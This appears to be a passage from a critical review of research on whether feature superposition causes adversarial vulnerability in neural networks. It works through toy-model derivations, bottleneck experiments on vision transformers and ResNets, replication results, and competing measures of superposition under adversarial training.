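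Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip. It may occur because an active feature in an antipodal pair pushes its partner's value below zero. The ReLU then sets that value to zero, and a small change to the input cannot make it positive again. Gradient masking could also cause part of the dip, because a single-step attack gets no gradient through a ReLU that outputs zero. The added noise is meant to reduce this problem, but an attack with many steps would be a better check.

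They also tested the reverse direction by training new autoencoders on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. Features in the ordinary network they examined overlapped about twice as much, on average, as those in its adversarially trained counterpart. Elhage and colleagues had tried something similar and could eliminate superposition completely only with attacks as large as 80% of the input's length.

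However, the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would suggest. A line fitted to the ordinary networks would have overestimated how vulnerable the adversarially trained ones were. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others, even when total superposition is the same.

A critic of Elhage and colleagues' experiment objected that it shows only a correlation between superposition and vulnerability, because a network that learns more features also gives the attacker more features to use. Gorton and Lewis intervened by changing sparsity, but that changes the data as well as the network. They argue that the change in data should work against their result, because when fewer features are active, fewer ReLUs pass a signal and the network should be harder to attack. The adversarially trained networks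 help separate the effect of superposition from that of the data because, at each sparsity, they learned from the same kind of data as the other networks but have less superposition.

The same critic objected to the measure itself. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying a layer's weights by ten raises $\|W\|_F^2$ a hundredfold without changing how the network classifies anything. A commenter replied that the toy autoencoder has no such freedom, because it reads features with the same matrix that wrote them and has to reproduce their original sizes. Elhage and colleagues also define a dimensionality for each feature,

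$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The sum covers every feature, including $i$. The result is 1 for a feature with its own dimension and ½ for each member of an antipodal pair. Rescaling the weights does not change the result, and the results broadly agree with the simpler count. The critic accepted the point about the shared matrix, and the commenter agreed that the count does not apply to other kinds of network.

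### From the count to the angles

A count cannot distinguish two networks that arrange the same number of features differently. To predict a particular attack, we need the directions themselves. Stevinson and colleagues designed a classification task for this purpose. Each input consists of $k$ blocks of numbers between 0 and 1, and each block holds the evidence for one class. The correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. The network has no ReLU. It computes

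$$h = W_e x, \qquad z = W_d h,$$

where $h$ has only $m$ dimensions, fewer than the number of classes, and $z$ holds the class scores. The rows of $W_d$ are the readout vectors $w_1, \dots, w_k$. These networks classify more than 95% of ordinary inputs correctly.

Because the correct label depends only on sums, Stevinson and colleagues can recompute it after an attack. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct label.

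Suppose an attacker wants the network to answer $k$ instead of $j$. Adding $\delta$ to the input changes the difference between the two scores by

$$\Delta(z_k - z_j) = (w_k - w_j)^{\top} W_e\,\delta = g \cdot \delta, \qquad g = W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g \cdot \delta$ is at most $\|g\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$, with equality only when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $g$. The best $\ell_2$ change is therefore proportional to $W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$, as Stevinson and colleagues state in their Proposition 1. The smallest change that closes a gap of $z_j - z_k$ has length $(z_j - z_k)/\|g\|_2$. We can compute the direction from the weights, but need to run the network once on the input to find the length.

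For input number $i$, whose direction in the hidden layer is $v_i$, the change is proportional to $v_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)$. It is zero if $v_i$ is perpendicular to $w_k - w_j$, the difference between the two readout vectors. Otherwise the attacker should change that number too, even if it is evidence for some other class.

Stevinson and colleagues use two three-class models to show why the angles matter. In both, $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1)$. In Model A, $v_3 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which is the crowded drawing described earlier. In Model B, $v_3 = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Let each class have a single input number, and let its readout vector equal its feature direction. The lead of class 2 over class 1 is then

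$$\text{A: } z_2 - z_1 = x_2 - x_1, \qquad \text{B: } z_2 - z_1 = x_2 - x_1 - \sqrt{2}\,x_3 .$$

The input $(0.4, 1, 0)$ belongs to class 2. Considering only classes 1 and 2, the correct class leads by 0.6 in both models. In A, the shortest change that closes this lead points along $(1, -1, 0)$, which has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the attacker needs a change of length $0.6/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.42$. This moves the input to $(0.7, 0.7, 0)$, where the two classes have equal scores and equal true evidence. If the attacker goes further in this direction, the network correctly scores class 1 above class 2, because the input now contains more evidence for class 1.

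In B, the best change points along $(1, -1, \sqrt{2})$, whose length is 2, so a change of length 0.30 is enough. It moves the input to about $(0.55, 0.85, 0.21)$, where both scores are 0.70, although the correct class is still 2 by a wide margin. With a slightly larger change, the network wrongly answers 1. Half of the fall in class 2's lead came from raising the third number, which is not evidence for either class.

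The comparison changes if we include the third class. In Model A, class 3 scores 0.99 on the original input, against class 2's 1, and a change of about 0.012 makes class 3 win. In Model B, class 3 needs a change of about 0.57, so class 1 remains the nearest rival at 0.30. Model A is therefore far more fragile on this input. Stevinson and colleagues note that their formula concerns pairs of classes and that other classes may lie between the two. For a complete forecast, the analyst has to calculate the size of the change needed for each rival and take the smallest.

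Both models have three features in two dimensions, or 1.5 features per dimension. The arrangement with the arrows 120 degrees apart has the same ratio, yet no attack of this kind can defeat it, so superposition alone does not guarantee vulnerability. To agree with the correct answer on every input, a linear network has to preserve the differences between the amounts of evidence for all $k$ classes. There are $k - 1$ independent differences, so the network needs at least $k - 1$ hidden dimensions. A perfect arrangement exists with exactly $k - 1$ dimensions, though training may not find it. With fewer dimensions, every linear network will get some inputs wrong, and the angles between the arrows determine which.

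### Does the attack follow the formula?

Stevinson and colleagues trained five networks of each size and attacked them with $\ell_2$ PGD, using 50 steps and five restarts. They measured the cosine between each successful perturbation and the direction given by the formula. It averaged 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions averaged zero. The two larger sizes gave the same results with a ReLU and a bias at the output.

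These numbers are less impressive than they look. In a linear network, $W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$ is exactly the gradient of $z_k - z_j$ with respect to the input. PGD follows a gradient, so it would be surprising if it went anywhere else. On each step it uses the gradient of the loss, which we can write as

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i\, W_e^{\top}(w_i - w_j),$$

where $j$ is the correct class and $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to class $i$. This is a weighted sum of the formula's directions for all the wrong classes. When one wrong class has nearly all the remaining probability, PGD moves in the direction that the formula gives for that class. The agreement shows that PGD works on these networks and that nobody made a mistake in the algebra. As a forecast of the change, the formula cannot beat the margin-and-gradient method, because here they are the same calculation.

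Comparing against random directions is also too easy a test, because any change that fools the network must shift the scores towards some wrong class, and so will usually match the formula's prediction in part. Researchers who independently repeated the experiment added a stricter baseline, keeping only the random directions that happened to fool the network.

| Classes and dimensions | PGD, Stevinson and colleagues | PGD, replication | Random directions, replication | Random directions that succeed, replication |
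|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 2 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 30 in 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| 90 in 30 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Counting only successful attacks explains most of the apparent agreement in the smallest network, but much less of it in the largest. The replicators think their PGD figures are higher because they let the attack continue to the best change it could find, whereas the original experiment stopped as soon as the network's answer changed.

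Attacks that do not use the gradient provide a fairer test, and Stevinson and colleagues tried two. SPSA estimates the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change, so it is still a kind of gradient attack, though a noisier one. Its cosines with the predicted direction were 0.86 for 30 classes and 0.79 for 90. Square Attack searches at random, and its cosine was 0.55 for 90 classes. That is well above the 0.21 for successful random directions, although the two figures come from separately trained networks and may involve different budgets. Attacks without gradients therefore still tend towards the predicted direction, but only loosely.

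The weights let an analyst break the gradient into meaningful parts. The gradient for Model B shows that an attacker should raise the third number, and the angles show that this works because $v_3$ points partly towards class 1 and away from class 2. Comparing the gradient with the direction that changes the correct answer, here $(1, -1, 0)$, also shows whether the network will be wrong when its answer changes. This comparison requires knowing the task exactly, which is possible only in a toy problem.

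The explanation also predicts the effects of altering the network. Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. The formula implies that attacks between the other classes should then leave that class's input numbers unchanged, and they did. An existing network's gradient could not have predicted this for a network that had not yet been trained.

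The replicators also ran a targeted attack for every ordered pair of classes. Attacks succeeded more often when the readout vectors interfered more strongly, so before running any attack, we can use the overlap between the vectors to rank the pairs by how likely an attack is to succeed. The replicators did not compare this ranking with one based on margins and gradients, so we do not know whether it is better.

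### Removing the superposition

If interference causes the errors, a network without interference should make none. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by giving the network as many dimensions as classes, so that it could make all the directions perpendicular. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget they tried. Any change to the input that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

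Yet the appendix to the same paper lists robust accuracies of only 98.7% with two dimensions and 92.0% with five, for networks with one class per dimension and a budget of 0.2. The most likely explanation is that the two results use different definitions of failure. For the control, the researchers recomputed the correct answer after the attack, whereas robust accuracy seems to use the original label. Suppose the evidence for two classes is 0.50 and 0.45. Lowering the first by 0.03 and raising the second by 0.03 makes the second class correct, so a perfect network will change its answer, which counts as a failure under the original label. Inputs that the network misclassified before the attack also lower robust accuracy. More classes mean more near-ties, which would fit the lower figure for five dimensions.

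| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The near-ties also make the rest of the table harder to interpret. Robust accuracy falls steeply as the number of classes per dimension rises, but the number of classes also rises within each column, so some of the fall may come from real changes in the correct answer. Those changes cannot explain most of the fall, because robust accuracy in the original experiment was 31.0% with six classes in two dimensions and 92.0% with five classes in five dimensions.

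The replication confirmed the downward trend but not the exact figures. The replicators trained their networks for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, which they believe made the two-dimensional ones more robust. They also ran PGD with random starting points and five restarts, as the paper describes, which the released code did not do. For ten classes in five dimensions, robust accuracy was 97.0% with the released code and 70.5% with theirs. Stevinson and colleagues had concluded that a wider network is more robust at the same number of classes per dimension, but the replication found this only at four classes per dimension, with almost no difference at three. A forecaster could have used the ratio of classes to dimensions to rank the networks in each column by robustness, but not to predict how many inputs would withstand the attack.

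### Predicting transfer

Stevinson and colleagues' second proposition concerns attacks that transfer between networks. Suppose that rotating all the directions in one network, both the $v_i$ and the readout vectors, gives those of another. A rotation $Q$ satisfies $Q^{\top}Q = I$, so the second network's best change is

$$(QW_e)^{\top}(Qw_k - Qw_j) = W_e^{\top}Q^{\top}Q(w_k - w_j) = W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

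The activations of the two networks may look completely different, but their best changes are identical. Only the angles and lengths matter.

Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the angles were by changing which features occurred together in the training data. In one version, the features were independent. In another, each feature was active together with a partner. In a third, the classes formed a ring, and neighbours tended to be active at the same time. For each version, they trained networks from different random starting weights and compared 45 pairs.

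With independent features, each network learned a different arrangement, and 5% of attacks transferred. Pairing the features raised the transfer rate to 33%, though it varied widely between pairs of networks. With the ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. The angles also became more similar in that order, with the correlation between two networks' sets of angles averaging 0.18, 0.47 and 0.92 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions.

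This comes closer to a useful advance prediction than the agreement with PGD does, because an analyst can compare the angles before trying the attack on the second network. Comparing the two networks' gradients would work as well, for the reason already given, but it requires both networks. The experiment suggests that someone who knew how features co-occur in the data could predict, before training the second network, whether attacks will transfer to it. This evidence comes from three kinds of artificial data, and the inputs attacked also differed between them.

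Predicting the angles from the data is difficult because they also depend on the width of the hidden layer. Stevinson and colleagues report that paired features become perpendicular, but the replicators saw this only when the hidden layer had spare capacity. In narrower networks, paired features converged to a single direction. Elhage and colleagues had described both outcomes: correlated features tend to be perpendicular when there is enough space, close together when there is less, and merged when there is too little. The transfer rate in the replication still rose with the strength of the correlations, although it differed from the original rate for the pairs and the ring.

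### A prediction made by eye

All these attacks used formulas or gradients. In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, Wilkinson and Anley, working at the security company NCC Group, looked at a plot of feature directions, made a prediction, and drew the input by hand.

Their network classifies handwritten digits. It first computes up to 128 features, most of which were unused, and then splits into two branches. One branch classifies the digit directly from the features. The other compresses the features into two dimensions, expands them again and classifies the result with the same final layer. On ordinary digits, the compressed branch is only slightly less accurate than the direct one (94.34% compared with 95.81%).

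In the two-dimensional plot, the features for the digit 5 lay between those for 3 and those for 0. Wilkinson and Anley therefore expected the network to classify a combination of a 3 and a 0 as a 5. They drew one using only black and white pixels. Before the squeeze, the features for 3 and 0 were active and those for 5 were not. After the squeeze, the features for 5 were also active, and the network classified the image as a 5. The direct branch, which received the same features, favoured 3. This comparison is good evidence that the squeeze caused the error.

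The plot implied a particular wrong answer, and producing the image required no gradient. However, a drawing that combines two digits is not a small change to a correctly classified picture. There is no limit on the size of the change, and it is unclear whether the correct answer is 3, 0 or neither. Wilkinson and Anley also chose a promising combination and do not report how often such predictions come true. A test of every pair of digits, with the expected answers recorded beforehand, would be more convincing.

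### How far the toys can be trusted

Stevinson and colleagues forced the networks in these experiments to compress their features, and larger networks may fail for other reasons. They claim only that superposition can be enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and some networks are vulnerable without it. They then looked for the same pattern in image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer.

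The critic who questioned the features-per-dimension count also doubted that the theory fits larger networks. If superposition causes vulnerability and narrow layers force more of it, deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones with the same performance and number of weights. Experiments published in 2022 found the opposite. A commenter replied that the theory doesn't predict that deep, narrow networks will be less robust, because two networks that learn the same features with the same total number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition. The critic answered that a narrow layer must hold more information per neuron than a wide layer carrying the same total amount.

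They disagree over whether superposition depends on the width of each layer or on the size of the whole network. The toy experiments cannot settle this, since none compared deep, narrow networks with shallow, wide ones. Someone would have to measure superposition in both kinds of network, but Gorton and Lewis point out that this cannot be done directly in a real model, because nobody has a full list of such a model's features.

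## Image classifiers

A real image classifier has many nonlinear layers between the pixels and the output, but its readout vectors are as easy to copy as a toy network's. Stevinson and colleagues used these vectors to test whether the account that held in their toy networks also describes attacks on image classifiers. They asked how well the geometry of the last layer predicts an attack's effect on each class's score.

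### Reading an attack from the last layer

Their main network is a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts a picture into small patches and passes information between them through twelve layers. They trained it from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes. Before the final weight matrix $W$, they inserted a bottleneck, a linear map that compresses the network's summary of the picture into a vector $h$ of $m$ numbers. The class scores are $z = Wh$, and the rows of $W$ are the readout vectors. On CIFAR-10, these vectors have to overlap heavily when $m = 2$ but can stay nearly perpendicular when $m = 10$.

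Suppose an attack adds $\delta$ to a picture $x$ and makes the network answer with the target class $t$ instead of the source class $s$. Stevinson and colleagues describe the attack with two lists, each with one entry per class $c$:

$$r_c = w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s), \qquad a_c = \nabla_x z_c \cdot \delta .$$

The latent profile $r$ comes from the final weights alone. Its entry for a class is positive if that class's readout vector overlaps more with the target's than with the source's. The input profile $a$ requires the image and the attack, and estimates how much the pixel change raises each class's score.

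A successful attack has to raise the target's score relative to the source's, so the entries for these two classes would make the profiles look alike under almost any geometry. Stevinson and colleagues left them out and correlated the entries for the remaining classes, the bystanders. In one example, an attack that makes the network call a truck a car also lowers the score for the bystander "horse" and raises the score for the bystander "ship", and the readout vectors imply both changes.

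They trained five networks for each setting, attacked them with PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255, and averaged the correlation over the successful attacks. They also tested ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor a transformer's attention mechanism. They used ResNet-50 for STL-10 as well, because STL-10's 5,000 labelled images are too few to train the ViT.

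| Network and data | 0.2 dimensions per class | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| ViT, Tiny ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-50, STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| MLP-Mixer, CIFAR-10 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
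| MLP-Mixer, CIFAR-100 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The correlation falls in every row as the bottleneck widens. The drop is smaller at larger perturbation budgets. At 8/255, the ViT's correlation on CIFAR-10 falls only from 0.78 to 0.30. Lower accuracy alone does not explain the trend. A narrow bottleneck does make the ViT a worse classifier, but the ResNet-50's correlation also falls while its accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays between 94.5% and 97.2%.

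Most classifiers have no such bottleneck, so Stevinson and colleagues looked for the same effect without one. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, tends to confine a network's activations to fewer dimensions. They trained ViTs on CIFAR-10 with 384 activations in the last layer and counted how many perpendicular directions accounted for 95% of the variation in those activations. As they increased the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, this count fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerabilities by accident. However, they report no robust accuracy for these networks, so we don't know whether the attacks became more successful as well as more predictable from the readout vectors.

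### What the correlation measures

Stevinson and colleagues do not work out when the two profiles of a real classifier should agree. For the simplest attack, a single gradient step under an $\ell_2$ budget, a few lines of algebra are enough. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the bottleneck, the matrix that records how fast each of the $m$ activations changes with each pixel. By the chain rule, the gradient of class $c$'s score is $J^{\top}w_c$, so $a = WJ\delta$. The attack follows the gradient of $z_t - z_s$, which is $J^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$. Up to a constant factor, then,

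$$a = W J J^{\top}(w_t - w_s), \qquad r = W(w_t - w_s).$$

The profiles differ only by $JJ^{\top}$, which describes how easily pixel changes can move the activations in each direction. If every direction is equally easy, $JJ^{\top}$ is a multiple of the identity and the correlation is 1. A high correlation therefore indicates that the layers before the bottleneck respond fairly evenly. It isn't evidence of strong interference, because correlation ignores scale and would be the same if all the bystanders' overlaps were ten times smaller. The real attacks took many steps under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, so the formula describes them only approximately.

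High correlations are also easier to reach in a space with few dimensions. Suppose changing the pixels can move the activations twice as far in one direction of a two-dimensional bottleneck as in the other. $JJ^{\top}$ then stretches the first direction four times as much as the second, but the cosine between a vector's old and new directions is always at least 0.8. An average correlation of 0.89 is unsurprising for such a network.

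Stevinson and colleagues do not report the correlation that chance would produce, but we can roughly estimate it. For any vector $u$, $u \cdot JJ^{\top}u = \|J^{\top}u\|^2 \geq 0$, so $JJ^{\top}$ cannot turn $w_t - w_s$ by more than 90 degrees. Suppose it turns $w_t - w_s$ to a random direction within that limit, and the bystanders' readout vectors spread evenly in all directions. The expected correlation is then the average cosine of the turning angle, which is 0.64 in two dimensions, 0.50 in three, 0.38 in five and 0.26 in ten. The measured values for the ViT on CIFAR-10 in the same dimensions are 0.89, 0.81, 0.59 and 0.16. Much of the decline would therefore appear even if the earlier layers responded at random.

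On CIFAR-100, the same estimate gives correlations of 0.18 in 20 dimensions and 0.08 in 100, while the measured correlations are 0.61 and 0.34. These measured correlations are lower than those on CIFAR-10, but they are better evidence for the theory.

The ten-dimensional CIFAR-10 network falls below the estimate, probably because it has enough dimensions to space its ten readout vectors almost equally. Each bystander would then overlap about as much with the source as with the target, so $r$ would be close to zero for every bystander, leaving only small irregularities for the correlation to measure.

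A measured baseline would be better than this estimate. As in the replication of the toy experiment, one could collect random changes that happen to turn trucks into cars and measure how well their input profiles match $r$.

Unlike the input gradient, $r$ does not have to be recomputed for every picture. The last layer of a CIFAR-10 network gives 90 profiles, one for each ordered pair of classes, and they apply to all pictures. But the analyst has to know the target class to choose a profile. If the attacker accepts any error, the analyst cannot tell which of the nine possible profiles applies until the attack is over, and Stevinson and colleagues do not report whether the readout vectors predict which wrong class the attack will reach. The forecast also covers only the scores of bystanders, not which pixels to change, which pictures are most at risk or how large a change is required.

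The clean confusion matrix might give the same forecast without using the weights. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the arrangement of the readout vectors probably resembles this matrix, since a network that often confuses cats with dogs tends to place their vectors close together. They did not test whether $r$ predicts the bystanders' scores better than the matrix does. In the lay summary published by ICML, the conference where the paper appeared, they claim only that they can predict attacks in simple, controlled models and that they find "the same fingerprints" in image classifiers.

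### The pattern of attacks and the amount of damage

In the toy networks, robust accuracy fell steeply as more classes shared each dimension. Stevinson and colleagues also measured robust accuracy for the ViTs on CIFAR-10. In this table, interference is the average absolute cosine between pairs of readout vectors, and the corrupted pictures have everyday damage such as blur, noise or fog.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Interference | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Accuracy, corrupted pictures | Robust accuracy at 2/255 |
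|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

As the networks widened, interference fell to a fifth of its original value, but robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Of the pictures that each network classified correctly before the attack, the narrowest network still classified about 20% correctly under attack, and the widest about 15%. By this measure, the network with the most interference was the least fragile, although this may be because a less accurate network gets only the easier pictures right.

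Stevinson and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same figures. They wanted to rule out that a narrow bottleneck makes a network fragile simply by reducing its capacity. They argue that lower capacity should reduce accuracy on corrupted and attacked pictures alike. Accuracy on corrupted pictures falls along with ordinary accuracy, while accuracy on attacked pictures is low throughout. They take this contrast to be consistent with a specific geometric weakness.

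The contrast is evidence against an explanation by capacity. It is equally strong evidence against the idea that interference in the last layer determines how vulnerable these networks are, because a fivefold change in interference had almost no visible effect on vulnerability. The attack budget may partly explain this, since at 2/255 the attack fools every network on most pictures, which leaves little room for differences between networks to appear. It would be fairer to compare the networks at a smaller budget or by the smallest change that fools them on each picture.

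The algebra suggests why geometry could predict the pattern and miss the amount. Written with $J$, the margin-and-gradient estimate of the $\ell_2$ change needed to turn $s$ into $t$ is

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{z_s - z_t}{\|J^{\top}(w_t - w_s)\|_2}.$$

The denominator contains $J$ as well as the readout vectors, and the numerator depends on the picture. If the layers before the bottleneck become twice as sensitive in every direction, the required change halves while $r$ stays the same. The toy networks had only a single matrix before the bottleneck, which the analyst could read, whereas a ViT has twelve layers of nonlinear computation there. Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge that an attack uses whichever weakness requires the smallest change, and that superposition may be a secondary weakness in networks with spare capacity.

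Studying one network's last layer might still help to predict how another network will fail. To test this, Stevinson and colleagues compared the overlaps between readout vectors across networks trained from different random starting points. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between two networks' overlaps was 0.99 with two dimensions and 0.80 with ten, and on CIFAR-100 it stayed around 0.9. An analyst could therefore have used one network's last layer to predict much of another's before it was trained.

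This regularity disappeared in a pretrained network. Stevinson and colleagues took a ViT already trained on about 15 million labelled pictures, added the same kind of bottleneck and trained it further on CIFAR-10. The readout vectors ended up almost equally spaced, in an order that differed between runs. Their explanation is that networks trained only on CIFAR-10 struggle to tell the same pairs of classes apart, and this shapes the geometry. The pretrained network makes almost no mistakes on ordinary pictures, so nothing pulls particular classes together. For practitioners, who often start from a pretrained network, the training data would then be a poor guide to the geometry, and they would have to read each network's weights separately.

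### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

In the bottleneck experiments, researchers changed the geometry and examined the resulting attacks. Gorton and Lewis instead compared networks whose robustness they already knew. They used public ResNet18 classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, against $\ell_2$ attacks with budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. If superposition makes a network vulnerable, the more robust networks should have less of it.

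Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy for superposition. They mainly used TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ strongest features for each input. At $k = 8$, 16 and 32, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis reason that a layer with more superposition holds more features and has more of them active at once, so a fixed number of features captures less of the layer's activations. They could not think of any change in a network other than reduced superposition that would lower the error.

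One possible explanation is that adversarial training confines the activations to fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped just as much as before. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations, which removes differences in scale but does not rule out this explanation. Principal component analysis, which does not use sparse features, could serve as a control. If its error fell as much as the autoencoders' did, the autoencoder result would be weak evidence about superposition.

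Adversarial training might also reduce superposition for reasons unrelated to interference. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that it makes a network drop the features an attacker can most easily overwrite, leaving fewer to store. Elimadi tested this on toy autoencoders with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Thirty features took values up to 6, and the other 70 took values up to 0.2. At each of four sparsity levels, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features.

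The design of the data makes this outcome hard to avoid. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1, so the attacker could change a weak feature by about five times its largest possible value. Elimadi leaves a test on real networks to future work. If his account is right, superposition would fall as a by-product of a network becoming robust, and reducing superposition would not necessarily make a network safer.

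Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, question whether adversarial training reduces superposition at all. They also train a sparse autoencoder on a layer, but they measure how evenly the layer uses the features. The share of feature $i$ is its total activation over many inputs divided by that of all features together:

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j \sum_s |z_{j,s}|}, \qquad F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}.$$

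Here $z_{i,s}$ is the activation of feature $i$ on input $s$, and $N$ is the number of neurons in the layer. $F$ is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares, which Bereska and colleagues call the number of effective features. Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one feature has 70% of the activation and the others have 10% each, $F$ drops to about 2.6. In a layer with two neurons, $\psi$ would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. Bereska and colleagues count any $\psi$ above 1 as superposition. In toy models with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with a reference value computed from the weights.

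The number of effective features was then measured in networks trained against PGD attacks of increasing strength on datasets of handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training raised this number to as much as twice the baseline on two-class tasks but lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks.

For each network, they fitted a line to the feature count against the training budget and divided its slope by the baseline count, measured without adversarial training. A positive slope means that adversarial training adds features. They coded the number of classes (two, three, five or ten) as four levels of complexity. Each step up in complexity lowered the slope by 0.745 (standard error 0.122). At a training budget of 0.3, that lowers the feature count by about 22% of the baseline. In networks with one hidden layer, greater capacity raised the slope, by 0.220 for each unit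 of log width (standard error 0.037).

Bereska and colleagues describe two regimes. A network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while one whose task leaves it little spare capacity must drop some. ResNet-18 showed both changes on CIFAR-10. Its early layers lost up to half of their effective features, and the number in its late layers grew up to fourfold, unless the researchers narrowed the network to a quarter of its normal width. Some results fit neither regime. On three-class tasks, for example, mild adversarial training added features and strong training removed them.

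These findings are a problem for ranking networks by counting features. If one network becomes robust by gaining features and another by losing them, the count does not change in a consistent direction. But $F$ measures how a layer distributes its activity, not the angles between its features. Two layers with the same $F$ can therefore have very different interference, as can toy networks with the same number of features per dimension.

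The two studies may be compatible. A ResNet18 separating 1,000 classes is much closer to its limits than one separating ten, so Bereska and colleagues' account would predict the reduction that Gorton and Lewis infer. Neither team tried its measure on the other's networks.

Their proxies could also disagree about a single network. A layer might concentrate on a few strong features and also carry a diffuse background that no small set of features can reproduce. If adversarial training removed the background and spread the activity evenly over a hundred features, with five active at a time, a TopK autoencoder would reconstruct the layer better. Gorton and Lewis would interpret this as less superposition, but $F$ might go up.

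*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), helps show how the two studies differ. It defines a measure of superposition as the number of features per dimension that a given type of decoder can recover to within a stated error. Neither study holds that error constant. Gorton and Lewis fix the number of active features and compare the error. Bereska and colleagues fix the autoencoder's sparsity penalty, so both the error and the number of active features can change. A fixed penalty is also sensitive to scale. If adversarial training makes the activations larger, the same penalty weighs less against the reconstruction error, and more features become active. Bereska and colleagues describe no standardisation that would prevent this, although they found in a separate test that too weak a penalty inflates the count.

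Researchers could first test whether the conflict is real by applying both measures to the same networks, with the reconstruction error held equal. The networks would be trained with and without attacks, at several widths, and on both ten and 1,000 classes. This comparison would not show whether superposition causes vulnerability, because adversarial training changes many things in a network besides its features.

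Testing whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability requires changing the superposition directly and then attacking the model. Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to do this in real models. Bereska and colleagues suggest using activation functions that discourage superposition, or synthetic tasks in which the experimenter sets the sparsity. The bottleneck in Stevinson and colleagues' ViTs is already such an intervention, but it was applied only to the last layer, and robust accuracy barely changed. An experiment that reduced interference in every layer while keeping ordinary accuracy constant would be much more informative.

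### Features in the intermediate layers

If interference matters in the earlier layers, attacks should detectably change feature activations there. Gorton and Lewis predicted that an attack would activate more features than an ordinary picture does, because it has to change many overlapping features at once. They counted the active features in their autoencoders for 100,000 images in each condition. In the last stage of ResNet18, clean images activated 126 features on average, and PGD images activated 351. Images attacked with the single-step fast gradient sign method activated 128. In the first layer, PGD raised the count only from 36 to 40.

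The large increase in the last stage agrees with Gorton and Lewis's prediction, but it could have other causes. An autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may need many features to describe any unusual input. Gorton and Lewis did not include images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

Stevinson and colleagues included random noise in a preliminary study of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. They used existing autoencoders with 49,152 features for each 768-dimensional layer and compared 10,000 pictures with successfully attacked versions. They first replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network. If the reconstruction had filtered out the attack, the autoencoder's features could not explain the error.

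In layers 2, 5 and 8, reconstruction from sparse features left accuracy on clean pictures at 99% and raised accuracy on attacked ones from zero to only 1% or 2%. The sparse features therefore preserve most of what makes the attack work. In layer 11, the reconstruction restored the right answer for 11% of the attacked pictures but caused errors on 14% of the clean ones. Stevinson and colleagues also plotted how many features were active in each condition, how strongly, and how many the attacked and original pictures shared. They present these plots as exploration for later work and make no predictions from them.

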